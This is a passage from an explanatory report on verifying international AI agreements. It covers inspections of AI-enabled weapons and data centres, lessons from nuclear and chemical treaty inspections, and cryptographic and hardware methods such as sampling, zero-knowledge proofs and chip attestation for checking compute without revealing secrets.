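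Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide in this way. Checkpoints might slow a weapon down, and opening parts of it to inspection could help hackers. States would therefore probably have to agree which parts belong in the zones, then build the zones into new weapons.

Even a well-designed checkpoint would show only where an order came from. An operator who approved every AI-suggested target without looking would still pass the inspection. Harack and colleagues add that an automated system elsewhere could send the order by remote control. The rule would still impose some restraint, because the drone would depend on a communications link that an enemy might jam.

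Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips, which would expose less than reading code. If the weapon-release system has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. But ordinary processors can run AI too, though often more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone. A large drone might have an AI chip for a permitted purpose such as navigation. Mittelsteadt therefore recommends the method as a first check, which closer inspection could follow.

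None of these inspections would show what happened afterwards. To detect later changes, inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the code. Mittelsteadt hashes the King James Version of Genesis, reducing its 39,808 words to 64 characters. Nobody can practically reconstruct code from its hash, so inspectors could keep the hash without learning the code's secrets.

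Hashes would change after permitted updates as well as forbidden ones. If an air force updated its drones every month, inspectors might have to return each time to find out what had changed. They could reduce the number of visits by hashing only the verification zone, so that an update to fuel management wouldn't change the hash. A device on the drone could also compute and broadcast the hash automatically, but a rival might use the broadcasts to count the drones in operation. Harack and colleagues suggest sending the records in daily or weekly batches to conceal the number.

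Mittelsteadt also proposes scrambling the code so that it still runs but nobody can understand it. Inspectors could then keep a copy and compare it with the code they found on later visits. But at the time, the US defence research agency DARPA estimated that an attacker could break the best available techniques in about a day. Even if nobody broke the scrambling, a rival could use the code to study what the weapon can do and look for weaknesses.

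His most unusual proposal uses Van Eck radiation, the electromagnetic signals that electronics emit while running code. A sensor would learn a drone's normal signals and report any unfamiliar pattern, without reading the code. In DARPA-funded research, a similar system detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But a cheating state would try to fool the sensor, while the owner of an infected computer wants the malware found. Worn chips, power lines and radar jamming could also change the signals, so the sensor might raise false alarms whenever the drone flew somewhere new.

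*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting verification devices designed for data centres to the AI chips in drones. A state could switch off such a device at any time, though it might be deterred by the risk that its rival would do the same. The paper leaves open how foreign inspectors could check that the device was correctly installed without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

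### Why better equipment may not be enough for weapons

Harack and colleagues examine several other ways to check AI-enabled weapons. One is for a state to show that a weapon has too little computing power, memory or electricity to operate autonomously. Inspectors might be able to confirm this without reading any software, but they would still have to examine the hardware. The limits would need regular revision as small chips improved.

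A more ambitious method would allow software control but restrict which AI model the weapon could use. The two sides would watch the owner load an approved model in a jointly checked facility, and the weapon would then encrypt the model with a key unique to that device. Inspectors could later confirm the model's fingerprint, perhaps even from wreckage, without being able to read the model. As of July 2025, Harack and colleagues knew of nobody who had built the necessary hardware and facilities, and they guessed that building them might take several years.

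A weapon could also record its decisions for later inspection. Its owner would hand over a digital fingerprint of each record when it was made, so that nobody could secretly rewrite it, and reveal the contents only when they were less sensitive, perhaps years later. The delay would protect current operations, but the other side might learn of a violation only after the war it had affected. It would also be extremely difficult to turn the laws of war into rules that a computer could check on its own. If people reviewed the records instead, they would learn about the owner's operations, staff and equipment.

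Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded in July 2025 that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons face severe political obstacles, and that these obstacles would probably remain even if the technology improved. No government has tested this conclusion by negotiating inspections of these devices. But it is consistent with diplomacy on autonomous weapons, where states increasingly prefer measures that each would apply to itself, with very little foreign access.

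Inspectors could visit weapons factories instead. Scher and Thiergart rate inspections of military production as highly feasible within two to four years, but expect a lack of political will and the loss of secrets to be major barriers. Inspectors might not know what to look for when a weapon is of a new kind. A factory making autonomous drones might produce only the permitted version, and the owner could install the forbidden software elsewhere.

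Command systems are harder still to inspect, because there may be no separate weapon to examine. Software that recommends targets or plans an attack can run on ordinary military computers. According to the US Treasury secretary, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in the decisions. To check whether humans did, inspectors would have to follow orders through the chain of command, and they might learn who can authorise an attack, how long approval takes and what happens when communications fail. A staged demonstration would reveal fewer secrets, but it would show only that the system can work with human approval, not that it always does.

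Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology falls into the dead zone. An agreement might forbid attacks on certain targets, whether a person or a program chose them. Other states could often tell that an attack had happened without inspecting the software, but only after the damage was done. Detecting a violation that late might be tolerable for a small drone strike, but not for a nuclear launch.

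### Data centres as the favourable case

A large data centre is easier to find than a drone's software or a researcher's idea. Its number of chips also limits how much forbidden work it can do, whereas researchers' ideas have no comparable limit. Harack and colleagues note that the more of a data centre's computing capacity inspectors can account for, the less remains for secret use.

Finding a data centre is not enough. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that forbidden computation leaves no physical traces that distinguish it from permitted computation. American officials faced a similar problem with nuclear plants in the 1960s. They could often find a plant without sending inspectors, but usually couldn't tell what it was doing. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a data centre is visible but its uses are hard to tell apart, so whether it can be inspected safely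 depends on how integrated those uses are. If it does only one kind of work, inspectors may be able to check it much as they now check nuclear plants. If it serves customers, intelligence agencies and the military, it falls into the dead zone.

Daley raises this possibility of shared use in War on the Rocks but doesn't establish how common it is. Harack and colleagues think near-term methods might work for less sensitive civilian AI but would do less to protect military secrets. They estimate that a crash programme could provide politically workable verification for a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider and more reliable coverage would probably take one to three years of intense effort. Both estimates assume that engineers can make secrecy-preserving checks work in practice.

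Simpler controls would expose less. For example, Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit connections between groups of chips would let inspectors check the wiring without seeing any of the work the chips do. Harack and colleagues cite Scher and Thiergart's estimate that such limits could make forbidden training about a hundred times more expensive. But the limits would hamper some permitted work and probably not amount to a complete ban. Operators might also have to rearrange their hardware if the parties changed the training threshold.

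States can also reduce integration by choosing where to put sensitive work. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the armed forces need the computing power of 1,000. Running military work on all 10,000 at different times would make the whole building sensitive, whereas keeping it in one closed hall of 1,000 chips would let inspectors examine the other 9,000 more freely.

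The closed hall would still leave a gap in the agreement, because its 1,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 116 days. A military hall of 100,000 chips would need little more than a day. Separation therefore works best when the armed forces need relatively few chips. If they need many, inspectors will want to know how the host uses the hall it is least willing to open.

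## Inspection rules that limit what inspectors learn

States that host arms-control inspections often want to keep some rooms closed. Negotiators usually agree in advance on where inspectors may go, what they may carry and what they may report. Inspectors will still notice things, but these rules can reduce how much they see and how much of that reaches a rival government.

The simplest rule limits inspectors to an agreed list of sites. Under several of their nuclear treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) reported the number, types and locations of the weapons covered, and inspectors checked those reports (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors therefore had a reason to visit a missile base but not a tank factory. But a cheating state can leave its secret sites off the list. Baker notes that the early system for inspecting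 civilian nuclear plants concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

Treaties also limit how many visits each side can make and how long they last, which restricts how much inspectors can see and leaves them little time for anything but their task. The host usually has some say over who comes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a state reject individual inspectors in advance, but not after it receives notice of an inspection, because it could then use rejections to cause delay.

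Inspectors may bring only approved instruments, and the host can examine each one at the airport. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the record of a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries, reports that this could take four to six hours. At the time, the approved list excluded digital cameras because their images were too easy to manipulate. Inspectors could instead ask the host's staff to take instant photographs and print one copy for each side. The host therefore controlled what was in the frame and knew which pictures the inspectors had.

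Inspectors also have a duty of confidentiality. The convention's annex on confidential information is as legally binding as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, must discipline staff who leak secrets, and in serious cases can waive their immunity from prosecution. But the organisation is not liable for the leak, and punishment cannot undo the disclosure of a secret to a rival.

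### What missile inspectors saw

The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Other inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed. The owner could first remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system, so the inspectors saw each missile destroyed without seeing its most secret parts.

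The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons, with up to 28 short-notice visits a year. Most of the work was simple measurement, according to Baker. He sees a lesson in how the superpowers tried inspections on less important missiles before accepting them for more important ones. They also told each other where their nuclear bases were, information that may be more sensitive than the location of most data centres.

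New START, which took effect in 2011, cut the inspection quota to 18 a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. The host could cover each warhead to hide its design but not its presence. If the host said an object on the missile was not a warhead, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The treaty limited the number of warheads, so inspectors could verify compliance without learning how any of them worked.

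Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of these systems, and says they detected the few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned missile. This record can't include violations that went undetected. The best-known detection, of Russia's banned 9M729 cruise missile, came from American intelligence rather than inspectors. Russia tested the missile after INF inspections had ended in 2001.

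The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before suspending them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, before inspections had resumed, Russia closed its sites to inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The following February, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. The treaty expired in February 2026 without another inspection.

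Putin complained partly about secrets leaking through inspections, but Russia had accepted visits under the same limits for nine years. After it invaded Ukraine, letting inspectors see a bomber base could seem much more dangerous, and the war had also removed most of the goodwill that might have saved the treaty. Good inspection rules can make visits tolerable between rivals, but probably not between governments close to fighting each other.

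### Managed access, from request to report

New START inspectors could visit only listed sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. Few governments would accept this without managed access, which lets the host restrict what inspectors see. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the procedure.

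The accusing state must name the country, describe the suspected violation and provide the information that led to the suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping one requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, so Tucker points out that a member who stays away in effect votes for the inspection. Citizens of the accusing and accused states cannot be on the inspection team.

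These are the deadlines for a site that the host has not declared:

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country | The host learns which site they will inspect |
| 12 hours after they arrive | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after they arrive | The host accepts the requested boundary of the site or proposes another |
| 36 hours after they arrive | The host brings the inspectors to the site |
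| 108 hours after they arrive | The host lets them inside |
| 84 hours after they enter | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after they return to their office | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The host receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits the final report |

A boundary proposed by the host must enclose the whole area the accuser asked for. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary is used. Meanwhile, inspectors can take air and soil samples from a strip 50 metres wide around the boundary. They can also inspect vehicles leaving the site, but not people or private cars.

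Before the inspectors go in, the host briefs them and points out what it considers sensitive. The team then draws up a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a room. It can ask the team to pick a random share of the buildings instead of visiting them all. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so the inspectors can detect a nerve agent without learning the recipe for a new medicine.

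In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it withholds is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive method they think acceptable, and they can't seek or keep information that is clearly irrelevant.

The final report covers the facts relevant to the suspicion and how much access the host gave. More detailed information stays at the OPCW. The host can ask the OPCW to remove confidential material from the draft, but the OPCW decides whether to remove it.

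The accusing state can send an observer, who is not bound by the inspectors' duty of confidentiality. In one British exercise, according to Tucker, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect. The host confined him to a small room, so he called a press conference and accused the host of concealing essential information. A real host can refuse an observer, but the inspectors will mention the refusal in their report.

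The deadlines could be a serious problem for AI inspections, because a host might have five days between learning which site was under suspicion and letting inspectors in. Traces of a chemical agent may survive five days of cleaning, but a data centre's operator could delete the records of a training run in minutes. Removing thousands of chips unnoticed would be much harder. A challenge inspection on this model would therefore be better at finding hidden hardware than at establishing what it had been used for, unless the host had lodged tamper-evident records beforehand.

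### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state requested a challenge inspection, or the convention's separate investigation of alleged chemical weapons use, between 1997 and July 2025. Some states did suspect violations. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without asking for an inspection. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, Britain accused Russia but asked the OPCW only to confirm what the poison was.

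Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, suggest several reasons. A request is an open accusation, and some governments call it a measure of last resort. It could also lead to a vote, in an organisation that prefers consensus, and ultimately to sanctions. Tucker adds that a government might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and that the accused might demand an inspection in retaliation. An accuser also risks embarrassment, because inspectors are unlikely to find conclusive evidence such as filled shells.

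The risk of leaking secrets appears in this list mainly as a fear of retaliation, since a government with secrets of its own may hesitate to start a round of mutual inspections. These reasons are informed guesses by people who know the system, and nobody has shown which one matters most.

States also had less confrontational options. In 2014, amid growing doubts that Syria had declared all its chemical weapons, the head of the OPCW negotiated special missions with the Syrian government. The missions made some progress, but Trapp and Tang report that by 2021 the number of gaps in Syria's declaration had not fallen. Inspectors and the new authorities discovered large quantities of undeclared weapons only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The doubts were justified, but ten years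 of visits by consent had not resolved them. A challenge inspection might also have failed, since inspectors would have needed to know where to look in a country at war.

The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, but by May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not said where an inspection team could enter their country. In November 2026 the organisation had not received a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, and its head said that operational activities would pause in December. A right to inspect anywhere deters cheating only if someone might use it and inspectors would be able to come.

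New START's visits were easier to request because each side had a yearly quota and didn't have to accuse the other of anything. An AI agreement could likewise give each party a few short-notice visits to use as it liked, including some to undeclared sites. A request would then be less of an insult, but hosts would have to expect visits even when nobody suspected them, so they might insist on a small quota.

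### An inspection of a shared data centre

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above 10^25 operations, as in Daley's reference case. An inspection team visits a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The armed forces use 1,000 of the chips in a closed hall, and commercial customers use the other 9,000.

The inspectors' question has to be limited to whether this building could have carried out an undeclared run above the threshold in the past 90 days. Even at full speed for all 90 days, the closed hall's 1,000 chips would have performed about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The inspectors therefore don't need to know what those chips were doing. They need to confirm only that the hall holds no more chips than the host declared and that no data cables connect them to chips elsewhere.

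Inspectors could count the chips the way they count covered warheads. The host would shut the hall down, remove the storage drives and cover the screens and labels. The declared 1,000 chips should be in 125 servers, eight in each. The inspectors would count the servers, choose ten at random and open them to count the chips inside.

Checking ten servers at random is enough to catch a lie large enough to matter. The hall would need about 1,286 chips to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is 286 more than declared. A host could hide them by putting sixteen chips instead of eight in 36 of the servers. The chance that ten random choices would miss all 36 is (89/125) × (88/124) × … × (80/116), or about 3%. Five choices would catch the host 82% of the time. These figures assume that the chips are no faster than declared and that none are hidden behind a false wall.

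A cheating state could also spread a run over two inspection periods, because the closed hall would need only 116 days to finish it. If the parties limited the hall to 300 chips, a run would take more than a year. That would give inspectors several chances to notice other signs of cheating, but the count alone would still not rule out a run.

The customers' halls are harder to verify, even though inspectors can enter them freely. Their 9,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 13 days, so counting them proves very little. Inspectors can compare the identifier on each chip with the inventory, but they also need evidence of how the chips were used, and that evidence may contain customers' secrets.

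The team would include no officials from either country. The inspectors would leave their phones and watches at the door and carry only a paper checklist and an approved reader for the chip identifiers. If they needed a photograph, the host's staff would take it, and both copies could stay in a sealed safe on site in case of a later dispute.

The report on the closed hall could then state in one line whether the hall had too few chips to complete a run in 90 days, without giving the exact number or a floor plan. For the customers' halls, the report would list the total number of chips and any that did not match the inventory. The inspectors would still remember the building's layout, and their governments might question them about it.

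If the host refused to open the closed hall at all, it would have to suggest another way to answer the question. A power meter is poor evidence of what chips are computing, but it could help inspectors estimate the maximum number of chips. Suppose the hall's only power line can carry 1,200 kilowatts and each chip, with its share of the other equipment, needs at least one kilowatt. The line can then supply at most 1,200 chips, which is enough for the 1,000 declared but fewer than the 1,286 needed. The inspectors would have to examine the line and check for generators, but they could do so from outside the hall.

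If the host rejected this too, the inspectors would report that they could not answer the question. The parties could agree beforehand to treat such a hall as full of chips. Refusing would then not count as proof of cheating, but it would use up part of the host's allowance or trigger a further visit.

Ownership could also cause delay. In the United States, if the owner of a private site refuses to let OPCW inspectors in, the government must obtain a criminal warrant. A site with three unwilling owners would require three warrants, according to Tucker. At a data centre, one company might own the building, another might own the chips, and many customers might have their own contracts. A treaty would therefore probably need national laws that settled the right of entry in advance.

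This inspection is much lighter than the one in the MIRI draft, in which Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. They think reliable checks on how the chips are used are likely to require such access. They hope that tamper-resistant features in the chips would later allow fewer inspections, and they accept leaks of sensitive information as one of the drawbacks.

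### Whether protections become hiding places

Each protection for an honest host could also help one that is cheating. A cover might hide a device that is legitimately secret or one that is forbidden. A host might propose a wider boundary to keep inspectors away from a sensitive building, or to give itself more places to hide what it had removed from a suspect one. Tucker reports that during a trial inspection of a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a shift change while inspectors were watching the gates. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums. They had no right to search private cars, so an employee could have driven away with incriminating documents, and a storage drive small enough to fit in a pocket could be removed the same way.

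The convention addresses this by requiring the host to offer another way to resolve the doubt. The best evidence that this can work comes from British trials at government sites. John Walker of the Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that no building had proved too sensitive for the host to provide some form of access. But both sides wanted these exercises to succeed. In American exercises at military sites, the hosts tended to make their opening briefing as uninformative as possible.

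A determined host could also meet the duty formally while showing inspectors little. It only has to make a "reasonable effort", and it decides how much of a cover to lift. The inspectors can report that they are not satisfied, but they can't force entry. The other parties would then have to judge whether the host was hiding a violation or a legitimate secret. American officials raised the same problem when they rejected the biological weapons protocol.

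How well the duty works depends on what the inspectors need to know. Warheads and chips are objects, so a host can cover their details and still let inspectors count them. But if inspectors need to know what a chip has been computing, the details the host wants to cover may be the evidence. Logging off the computers is harmless in a search for nerve agents, but in a data centre it could remove what inspectors came to check. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so its teams were not equipped for this kind of search. An AI inspectorate would need such experts, who would also understand more of the host's secrets.

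Governments could learn a good deal about how well such rules work by holding trial inspections before they sign a treaty. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa and several Western countries have held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW staff. A government could do the same at one of its own data centres. One group of officials would play the inspectors and another the host, who might or might not have hidden a forbidden run. Afterwards, the organisers could compare what the inspectors found out about any forbidden run with everything else they learned at the site.

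## Checking AI computation without revealing it

In the example of the shared data centre, the inspectors could clear the armed forces' closed hall by counting chips, but in the customers' halls they also needed evidence of what the chips had computed. Researchers have designed several protocols, or agreed sequences of steps, that could provide this evidence without exposing customers' data or a laboratory's methods. All of them need equipment that neither side has rigged. We assume for now that the equipment has not been rigged, because a protocol that fails even then isn't worth building equipment for.

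### Records, random pieces and re-runs

The main scheme repeats a small, random part of the host's work and checks whether the results match. Baker pointed to a 2023 design by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit as one way for chips to help verify compliance. Later proposals develop the same idea.

The host first keeps a full record of its work. For a training run, the record consists of the code, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. For inference, it consists of the model, the inputs and the outputs. The host holds on to the record and gives the verifier only a commitment to it.

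*ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on proving how a simpler kind of AI model was trained, explains that a commitment binds the host to particular contents while keeping them hidden. The host can make a commitment with a hash like the ones Mittelsteadt proposed for drone software, as long as it adds a long random string to each record before hashing it. Without that string, if a record could contain only "military" or "civilian", the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched.

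One short hash can cover a very large record. The host cuts the record into, for example, a million pieces and hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. Changing any piece would change the final hash. To open one piece later, the host supplies the piece and about 20 intermediate hashes, and everything else stays hidden. If the host sent a new final hash every day, it could no longer rewrite its records in the days before a challenge inspection. It could still delete them, but then it could not open the pieces inspectors asked for.

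Once the host has committed, the two sides choose pieces at random to check. A host that could predict the choice would keep honest records only for those pieces, and a verifier that could influence it might pick the pieces most useful to its spies. To prevent both, each side can commit to a secret number. They then reveal the numbers and combine them to select the pieces.

The host then takes the chosen pieces to a sealed facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, describes a version in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers inside, while the host controls what leaves the building. The computers confirm that each piece matches the commitment and rerun it, for instance from one saved copy of the weights to the next. They also check that each piece starts from the weights the previous one ended with. *A System Overview for Near-Term,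 Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) instead proposes that each side repeat the work on computers it trusts and then cross-check the results.

The check should report only a single pass or fail for the whole sample, which is one bit of information. Separate verdicts on 300 pieces would amount to 300 bits, enough to smuggle out the position of a secret site almost seven times. The host can also inspect the outgoing message. If it knows which tests the verifier is running, it can work out part of what the message should contain and look for anything else.

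### How many pieces to check

Suppose a fraction f of the pieces is false and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each check misses the false pieces with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the pieces are false, 100 checks have about a 63% chance of catching at least one, and 300 checks have about a 95% chance. The total number of pieces barely affects these chances, provided it is much larger than the sample.

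This means the checks require fairly little computation. If the host divides a run of 10^25 operations into 100,000 equal pieces, repeating 300 of them takes 3 × 10^22 operations, or 0.3% of the run. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100 chips could do this in three and a half days. But the host would need to store 100,000 copies of the weights. For a model with one trillion 8-bit weights, those copies would fill 100 petabytes, or 100,000 one-terabyte drives. Using 10,000 pieces instead would cut the storage to a tenth but raise the repeated computation to 3% of the run.

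The sample size depends on how large a violation the parties want to catch. In 90 days the customers' 9,000 chips could perform about 7 × 10^25 operations, so a forbidden run of 10^25 would take up a seventh of their capacity. If each piece covered the same amount of chip time, 20 checks would catch such a run 95% of the time. In a data centre a hundred times larger, the same run would be 0.14% of the total, and the verifier would need about 2,100 checks for the same chance of catching it.

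The formula assumes that a false piece always fails when the computers re-run it. If it failed only half the time, the verifier would need about 600 checks instead of 300. Honest work may also not repeat exactly, because rounding differences can build up when chips add the same numbers in a different order. The facility therefore has to accept results that are close enough, so some false results could pass. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might invent training records that seem to reproduce correctly although the training never happened. They list better tests for such forgeries as an open research problem.

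A strict comparison causes the opposite problem, false alarms. If 0.1% of honest pieces failed because of rounding or faulty hardware, a sample of 300 would include at least one false alarm 26% of the time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of Cankaya's paper posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and that the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation. It proposes identifying the typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on an investigation that reveals more at each stage, until the verifier can tell whether error or malice caused the anomaly. For example, the facility might repeat the failed piece on another machine before anyone asked to see its contents. An honest host with unreliable hardware could still end up revealing a lot.

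### Work missing from the record

Sampling shows whether the declared work is genuine, but not whether the host declared all its work. A host could keep perfect records of most of its chips' work and report the chips as idle while they did the rest.

The verifier therefore also has to add up the chips' time. In the customers' halls, it would have to account for about 86% of the quarter's capacity to leave too little for a forbidden run. If the chips were genuinely idle for 20% of the quarter, because of repairs or a lack of customers, the unused time could be enough for 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Re-running samples helps because it shows how long the declared work should have taken, so a host that mixed in other work would appear suspiciously slow. Power meters can narrow the gap a little further, although Kimpson and colleagues showed how much they miss. Scher and Thiergart concede that, for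 most methods, it is "non-trivial" to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

Automatic logs could make it harder to omit runs from a declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, describes inspectors analysing the logs of a sample of chips. If a chip had regularly logged a hash of the weights held in its memory, a hash that matched no declared run would reveal undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies hashing to the data entering and leaving a whole cluster.

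None of these checks covers chips that the host never declared. The host makes no commitments for a secret cluster, so the verifier has nothing to sample and must rely on chip records, informants and intelligence to find it. Baker and colleagues note that a rational cheat will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected. If the verifier would catch 95% of violations on declared chips but only 30% of those on hidden ones, its real detection rate is about 30%. A cheat could also split a run between the two, so that each part looked too small to matter. They suggest allowing for this, for instance by setting each route's limit at half the overall threshold.

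### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed facility. The host would keep its data and send the verifier a proof that the computation behind a cryptographic commitment was correct. According to *ZKBoost*, such a system needs three properties: an honest host can always convince the verifier, a host without valid secret data can't, and the verifier learns nothing except that valid data exists.

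Many of these systems turn the computation into equations that hold only if every step is right. They combine the equations into polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 5 but far longer. Two different polynomials with a million terms each can agree at fewer than a million values of x. A verifier that picks x at random from 2^128 possible values therefore has less than one chance in 10^32 of mistaking a false computation for a correct one. This check will almost certainly catch a single false step among trillions, which sampling would almost certainly miss. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials hide the host's data.

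*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviews what existing systems can prove. For inference, these systems can show that a particular committed model produced an answer from a given input, and recent ones cover a whole generated text in one proof. For training, they can prove each update to the weights and combine the proofs into one certificate for the entire run. Researchers have started with a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on, because the large base model stays fixed.

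*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove that a host followed set rules when fine-tuning a model. The verifier sees hashes of the starting model, the finished model, the dataset and the rules, along with the agreed budgets and confirmation that the host complied. The training examples and the calculations made from them stay hidden. The proof fails if the host used forbidden data, skipped an update or changed the training settings. A treaty could use this kind of proof to check that a declared run stayed within its budget, but the proof would not cover other runs.

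The obstacle is the extra computation the host must do for every operation it proves. If, hypothetically, proving an operation took 1,000 times as much work as performing it, proving a 10^25-operation run would take 10^28 operations. Cankaya's design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore relies on repeated computation and cross-checks for now, with zero-knowledge proofs to take over "if and when they become viable".

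Proving a narrower claim takes less work. One method in the 2026 review shows only that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, and the work required doesn't grow with the length of the training run. This method could support a rule on testing but not a limit on training, because it doesn't show how much computation was used to train the model.

Another way to reduce the computation is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a record of training that any verifier can check with little computation, even if the training program is malicious. This guarantee relies on the engineering assumption that a cheat can't imitate or alter the software that writes the record. The verifier also needs the model's full starting state. That reveals little if training starts from random numbers, but a host that was fine-tuning an existing model would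 have to reveal that model.

### Checks that need an outside judgement

All these proofs concern calculations a computer can carry out from start to finish. Some checks also need an answer from outside, such as an expert's opinion or the result of a laboratory experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for every check of this sort.

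They illustrate the problem with a company that claims to have a molecule that passes a set of laboratory tests, but keeps its structure secret. A table has a row for each of 2^m possible molecules and a column for each of m tests, and every result is as random as a coin toss. Each molecule passes all the tests with probability 1/2^m, so there is about a 37% chance that none does. A partner can't realistically find a passing molecule by trial and error, because there are far too many to try.

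Now suppose a dishonest company picks a molecule at random, invents perfect results for it and otherwise follows the honest procedure. It sends the same messages an honest company would send if the molecule had passed. The partner can tell the two situations apart only by having the laboratory test the molecule, and it has to know the structure to order the test. Any procedure that reliably catches the dishonest company must therefore let the partner learn the honest company's secret. This is true even if checking can take much longer than the original tests, and even if the procedure only has to keep the partner from recovering the whole secret.

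Chiesa and colleagues also propose a workaround. If the laboratory digitally signs each result, the company can order the tests itself and prove in zero knowledge that the laboratory signed passing results, without telling the partner which molecule was tested. The laboratory still knows the molecule, and both sides have to trust it to sign only true results.

The theorem has little bearing on most of the checks an AI treaty would need. Counting operations, re-running a piece of training and scoring a model on a fixed test are ordinary computations, and the paper cites earlier systems that audit private models in this way. The theorem matters more if experts or a laboratory had to judge a model's answers, as they might under a ban on releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A joint panel could sign its judgements, but it would then see the answers. Even for checks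 of this sort, the theorem shows only that some have no private method, assuming the outside answers look random, so a particular treaty check might still have one.

### Signed reports from secure chips

A secure chip can run a program in an isolated area that the rest of the computer can't read, then sign a statement identifying the program. This is called remote attestation. Companies already sell it to customers who don't want a cloud provider to see their data. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) reports that the technology has spread from ordinary processors to GPUs, that Microsoft offers an AI service based on it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have similar efforts under way.

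For a treaty, the chip could sign a certificate stating that a model came from particular code and data, identified only by their hashes. Baker and colleagues note that a limited version of such certificates already exists. They also outline how the chip's basic software could issue a certificate for every job, so that the host couldn't discard the incriminating ones. The software would have to recognise model weights and data even if the host had disguised them, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

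Secure chips can also protect both sides' secrets during a test. The host supplies its model, the verifier supplies its questions, and the chip runs only a program that both have read in advance. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues describe a prototype they built for developers and auditors who don't trust each other. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology.

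Attestation adds little computing compared with a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip only has to do the work once and sign the result. But *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that attestation shows that particular code ran, not that the code enforced the right policy on disclosure. If the agreed program didn't count fine-tuning towards a training limit, a state could exceed the limit by fine-tuning and still produce genuine certificates.

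A related design might help with undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes chips that slow down or stop unless an authority regularly renews a signed licence. Checking the signature takes only about 40,000 of a chip's tens of billions of transistors. Without renewals, a hidden cluster of such chips would soon become useless. The design would not affect older chips, and a state might not want its rival to have a say in whether its computers work.

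### Traffic, sensors and the methods compared

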